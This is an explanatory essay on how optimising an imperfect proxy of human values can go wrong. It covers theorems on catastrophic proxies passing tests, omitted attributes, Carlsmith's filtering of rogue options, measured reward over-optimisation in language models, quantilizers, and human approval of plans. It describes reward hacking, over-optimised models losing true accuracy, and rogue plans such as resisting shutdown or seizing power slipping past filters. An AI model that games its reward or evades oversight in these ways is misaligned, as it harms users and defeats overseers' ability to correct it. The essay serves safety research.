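In their finite model, all values lie between 0 and 1, and the test allows g to differ from f on at most a fraction β of the states. Suppose that people don't value all states equally and rate none of them as perfect, so f never reaches 1. A catastrophic proxy can then pass the test exactly when

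$$\beta \ge \frac{1}{|X|},$$

where |X| is the number of states. The proof copies the railway example: take f and change the score of the worst state to 1. If β is any smaller, the test allows no disagreement at all, so only f itself passes.

Twenty switches have 1,048,576 possible settings, so β would have to be below about one in a million. Random testing can't realistically establish that, because researchers would need about 3.1 million random tests to be 95% sure of including one particular setting.

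The result is milder if people rate many states as perfect. Provided that f takes at least three different values, the threshold becomes

$$\beta \ge \frac{|X_{f=1}| + 1}{|X|},$$

where $|X_{f=1}|$ is the number of perfect states. If a tenth of all states are perfect, a catastrophic proxy has to be wrong about more than a tenth of them, because it must underrate every perfect state as well as overrate the worst one. This is less reassuring than it sounds. A proxy could leave the perfect states alone and give the worst state a score of 1 too, which takes a single error. It wouldn't count as catastrophic, because some optimisers would choose a perfect state, but others would choose the worst.

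Cross and colleagues also model a continuous world, in which each state is a point in an n-dimensional cube. A proxy now passes the test if the probability that it differs from f by more than α is below β. However small α and β are, a catastrophic proxy exists for every continuous f that ranges from 0 to 1. The main step in the proof is to add a spike at the worst state, thin enough for random tests to miss.

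The minimum width of a spike depends on how abruptly the value functions can change. Suppose that α is 0.1 and that neither f nor g can change by more than 10 per unit of distance. A proxy that scores the worst state at 1 must be wrong by more than 0.1 everywhere within 0.045 of that state. In one dimension, that region is at least 4.5% of the world, so a uniform test with a β of 4.5% would exclude all such proxies. In 100 dimensions, with distance measured as the largest difference along any one dimension, the region could be as small as $10^{-135}$ of the world, so limiting how abruptly the functions can change does not solve the problem.

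### How likely training is to find one

These theorems prove that bad proxies exist, but they don't show that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the proxy with the spike as "not particularly natural". They suggest modelling training as a preference for simple functions, but warn that the answer would depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity.

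They don't attempt the calculation, but a rough version is short. Let $g_x$ be the function "f, except that state x scores 1". A program for $g_x$ needs the program for f, the index of x and a line or so of code to make the exception, so

$$K(g_x) \le K(f) + \log_2|X| + c.$$

Under a prior that gives each function a weight of $2^{-K}$, all the one-exception functions together weigh at least

$$|X| \cdot 2^{-K(f) - \log_2|X| - c} = 2^{-c} \cdot 2^{-K(f)}.$$

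The combined weight of the exceptions hardly depends on the number of states. With a million states, specifying where the exception is takes 20 bits, which makes each exception about a million times less likely, but there are a million of them, so their combined weight stays within a constant factor of the true function's weight. Only exceptions at bad states do harm, so if a tenth of states are bad, the harmful exceptions have a tenth of this weight. Testing hardly helps, because each test rules out only the exception at the state tested. After 1,000 tests, 99.9% of the exceptions are still possible.

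If programs have no time limit, one catastrophic proxy has an even shorter description. This proxy equals f except that it gives the worst state a score of 1. Its program can search for the worst state instead of storing that state's index, so it is only a constant longer than the program for f, however large the world is.

A preference for simplicity therefore doesn't remove these proxies by itself, but the size of the constant matters a lot. In Python, the exception `if s == x: return 1` takes 19 characters, or 152 bits, which gives a negligible factor of $2^{-152}$. In a language where an exception takes five bits, the factor is 1 in 32. A learner that picks only the shortest hypothesis, as MDL does, would also choose f over any longer function with an exception.

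Neural networks are probably bad at learning isolated exceptions, since functions in which one small change reverses the answer are hard for them to learn. Their known errors follow patterns, such as favouring long or flattering answers. These patterns are a more realistic danger than a lone exception because they affect many cases, so an optimiser doesn't need to search a million states to find an affected case.

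### Leaving a value out or weighing it wrongly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies proxies that include only some of the attributes people value. In the model, people want more of every attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. If optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the agent could raise its score by moving resources from an omitted attribute to one in the proxy.

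Their example is a system that ranks content for users. Its designers care about the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but they put only the first two in the proxy. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100, so the highest possible total is 20. Suppose the four start at 3, 4, 6 and 6, for a total of 19, and can't go below zero. Maximising a proxy that adds the first two then moves them to about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, which lowers the total to 14.1.

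Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that true value can end up arbitrarily low if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The result requires *compactness*, which roughly means that no attribute can rise or fall without bound while the state stays within the resource limit and its total value stays above a given level.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), finds compactness both too weak and too strong. Suppose a world's value is its happiness x plus its beauty y, neither of which can be negative, and resources allow any state with $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends up with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. That is a loss if x and y both started at 3, but a small gain if both started at 2. Compactness holds in both cases, so it is too weak to guarantee harm. It is too strong because it rules out every value function with a limit to how bad things can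 get, and such functions are quite reasonable.

Neth proposes another condition, which is that some feature the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and any possible state with that feature at its minimum would be worse than today's. If this holds, maximising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The condition is plausible for a feature like freedom, but the result doesn't show how soon the harm would come.

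Neth also points out that a proxy can be simpler than true values without omitting anything. If true value is a weighted sum of x and y and nobody knows the weights, the proxy x + y still depends on both. Cross and colleagues' third model covers such proxies. The agent wants more of every attribute that people want, but may trade them off at different rates than people would. It ends up on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where one attribute can rise only if another falls. For a bounded set of possible states, an η-catastrophic proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a human value of η or less. A restaurant agent that cares about both meals served and customer satisfaction could therefore serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody. A completely catastrophic result requires a frontier with an unusual shape.

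The next table shows the share of the best possible value that an agent achieves under each of four proxies. The two attributes, a and b, cannot be negative. The round frontier is $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, and the straight one is $a + b = 1$.

| Proxy | True value 2a + b, round frontier | True value 2a + b, straight frontier | True value a × b, round frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 95% | 50% to 100% | 100% |
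| a + 2b | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| a only | 89% | 100% | 0% |
| b only | 45% | 50% | 0% |

Omitting b can do less harm than giving it too much weight, as in the first two columns. In the third, each attribute is worthless without the other, so omitting either loses all the value. The number of missing bits is therefore a poor predictor of the loss. A wrong weight can do more harm than a missing attribute, even though a weight takes only a few bits and the definition of an attribute might take gigabytes.

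Marklund and colleagues give an example in which even a small error is disastrous. An agent must pass through an intermediate state to reach its real goal, and the proxy gives a small reward for being there. If the real goal is hard enough to reach, the agent gets a higher average proxy reward by staying in the intermediate state. Similarly, someone saving for a house might never buy it if they placed a little value on having money for its own sake.

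### Whether values have to be exactly right

Not every error is like this. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would count as misaligned under a common definition, but arguments that misaligned AI would permanently disempower humanity depend on a much stronger kind of misalignment.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* (2025), Carlsmith accepts that the fragility argument applies to an AI that has long-term goals of its own and optimises the whole future for them as hard as it can. But he thinks developers should instead build AI that follows instructions and rejects *rogue* options such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

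Carlsmith argues that rejecting options is more like recognising photos of cats than like producing the most cat-like image. A classifier with a slightly odd idea of cats can still label most photos correctly, but a search for its top-scoring image depends far more on that idea being accurate. Similarly, an honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available. An AI with a slightly different concept, which he calls "schmonesty", would be just as safe if it ruled out the same dangerous actions in the situations it actually met. Even if an AI did look for the most schmonest action, that action probably wouldn't involve taking over the world.

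The filter still faces some optimisation pressure, because the AI picks its favourite among the actions that pass. Suppose that the filter misses one rogue plan in 1,000 and that rogue plans would serve the AI's task best. With ten such plans available, there is about a 1% chance that at least one gets through, but with 10,000, at least one almost certainly will. Carlsmith discusses this problem, which other writers call the *nearest unblocked neighbour*, and relies partly on limiting how many rogue options an AI has. He still considers it extremely dangerous to depend on the restraint of smarter-than-human AIs with strange motives.

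He also observes that the argument from extremal Goodhart applies to any difference in values, however small, so it should apply between people too. On this argument, two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of perfect happiness would each see the other's ideal universe as nearly worthless. Carlsmith thinks many people's ideal futures would be far better than a universe of paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values are survivable even under strong optimisation, though AIs may differ from people much more than people differ from one another.

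Yudkowsky now puts less weight on near misses. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't rely heavily on the fragility thesis because current methods are unlikely to produce a near miss. He expects an AI to learn some terms of human values roughly right on its training data, but he expects the states that maximise those terms to be very different from what its developers hoped for. This claim concerns large errors on unfamiliar cases, so it could be true even if value weren't fragile.

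### Measured over-optimisation

In the best-known experiment on how real models behave when they optimise an imperfect score, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) used a fixed preference model, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained proxy models on its judgments, then optimised a language model's answers for a proxy's score. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) explains, they tracked the gold score against the KL divergence from the original language model. KL divergence can be read as the average number of extra bits needed to encode the optimised model's answers in a code designed for the original. The gold score rose roughly with the square root of the divergence, then fell. They also varied the amount of preference data but didn't find an explicit law for its effect, the relationship that would matter most for learning values.

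Optimising an imperfect score does not always lower true quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that overrates every answer by the same amount. Such a score still ranks the answers correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on methods that pick among a model's answers instead of retraining it. With these methods, true quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

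*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a clear decline in a model trained on legal reasoning. These are its results at three early points in a run of 476 steps:

| Training step | KL divergence | Proxy reward | True accuracy on 84 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.00093 | −0.350 | 50.0% |
| 30 | 0.00198 | −0.342 | 44.0% |
| 45 | 0.00725 | −0.088 | 33.3% |

Eighty-four cases is a small sample, but a comparison on 320 others gave the same result. After training, the model got 141 cases wrong that it had previously got right, and only four right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers had become about 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The decline began when training had barely changed the model, so over-optimisation doesn't require anything like superintelligence.

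Test accuracy can also be a poor guide to which preference model to optimise. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that preference models that reason in writing before giving a score consistently beat those that score directly on validation tests, but that this advantage shrinks, and often reverses, once another model trains against them. According to the survey, repeatedly retraining preference models on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, with smaller gains each time.

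In all these experiments, the harm was a worse answer. The experiments confirm that optimisation finds errors, but the optimisers were weak and could only choose text, so the results don't show that a small error leads to a worthless world.

### Optimising less, and asking first

If the trouble comes from searching too hard, one remedy is to search less. Cross and colleagues recommend research on *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer starts with a distribution of ordinary actions, such as what people would do in its place. It ranks them by its learned values and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. So if the learned values are wrong about a fraction ε of ordinary actions, then

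$$P(\text{picks an action it is wrong about}) \le \frac{\epsilon}{q}.$$

For an error rate of 0.1%, this gives:

| Fraction q | KL divergence from ordinary actions | Highest possible chance of a wrongly scored action |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.2% |
| 10% | 3.3 bits | 1% |
| 1% | 6.6 bits | 10% |
| 0.1% | 10 bits | 100% |

Average accuracy is useful again for a quantilizer, because the required error rate no longer depends on the number of possible states. For a maximiser in the finite model, excluding every catastrophic proxy could require an error rate below 1/|X|. A quantilizer with q = 10% needs an error rate of 0.1% to keep the risk at 1%. The Occam bound for reaching that rate with a description of 8,000 bits is about 5.5 million correctly labelled random examples.

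A quantilizer's drawback is that it rarely does anything much better than the best ordinary actions. The examples also have to come from the same distribution as the actions. Risks accumulate over repeated choices, so a hundred independent choices, each with a 1% risk of a mistake, have a 63% chance of including at least one. If some ordinary actions are catastrophic, a quantilizer may make them up to 1/q times as likely.

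Another remedy is for the AI to train several preference models separately and ask people before acting whenever the models' scores for a plan differ. At the railway junction, one model might give the crash a score of 1.0 and another 0.0, and a single question would settle which was right. This works only if the models make different mistakes. If they were all trained on labels that favour flattery, they would all give the flattering plan a high score and the AI wouldn't ask.

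A more cautious AI would ask people to approve each plan before carrying it out. In a world of a million states where its values are wrong about 1,000, people would have to reject at most 1,000 plans before it proposed one that it had scored correctly. They wouldn't have to check the other 999,000 states, because the optimiser would propose the ones it had overestimated most. But they would have to recognise a bad plan, which the owners of the vault couldn't do when a thief had covered the camera.

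People can also correct the proxy while the agent optimises it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under certain conditions, an agent reaches the best possible state if people keep updating its proxy. At each stage, the proxy contains the attributes whose changes currently matter most and least to true value, and the agent holds all the others constant. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute and its effect on true value, and that if they could do that, they would have little need for a proxy.

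Neth prefers the less demanding rule of stopping optimisation when things start to get worse, building a better proxy and trying again. People then need to know only whether true value is rising or falling. Even that can be difficult, since harm may appear long after the action that caused it or may have an unrelated cause. The rule also depends on the AI letting people switch it off.
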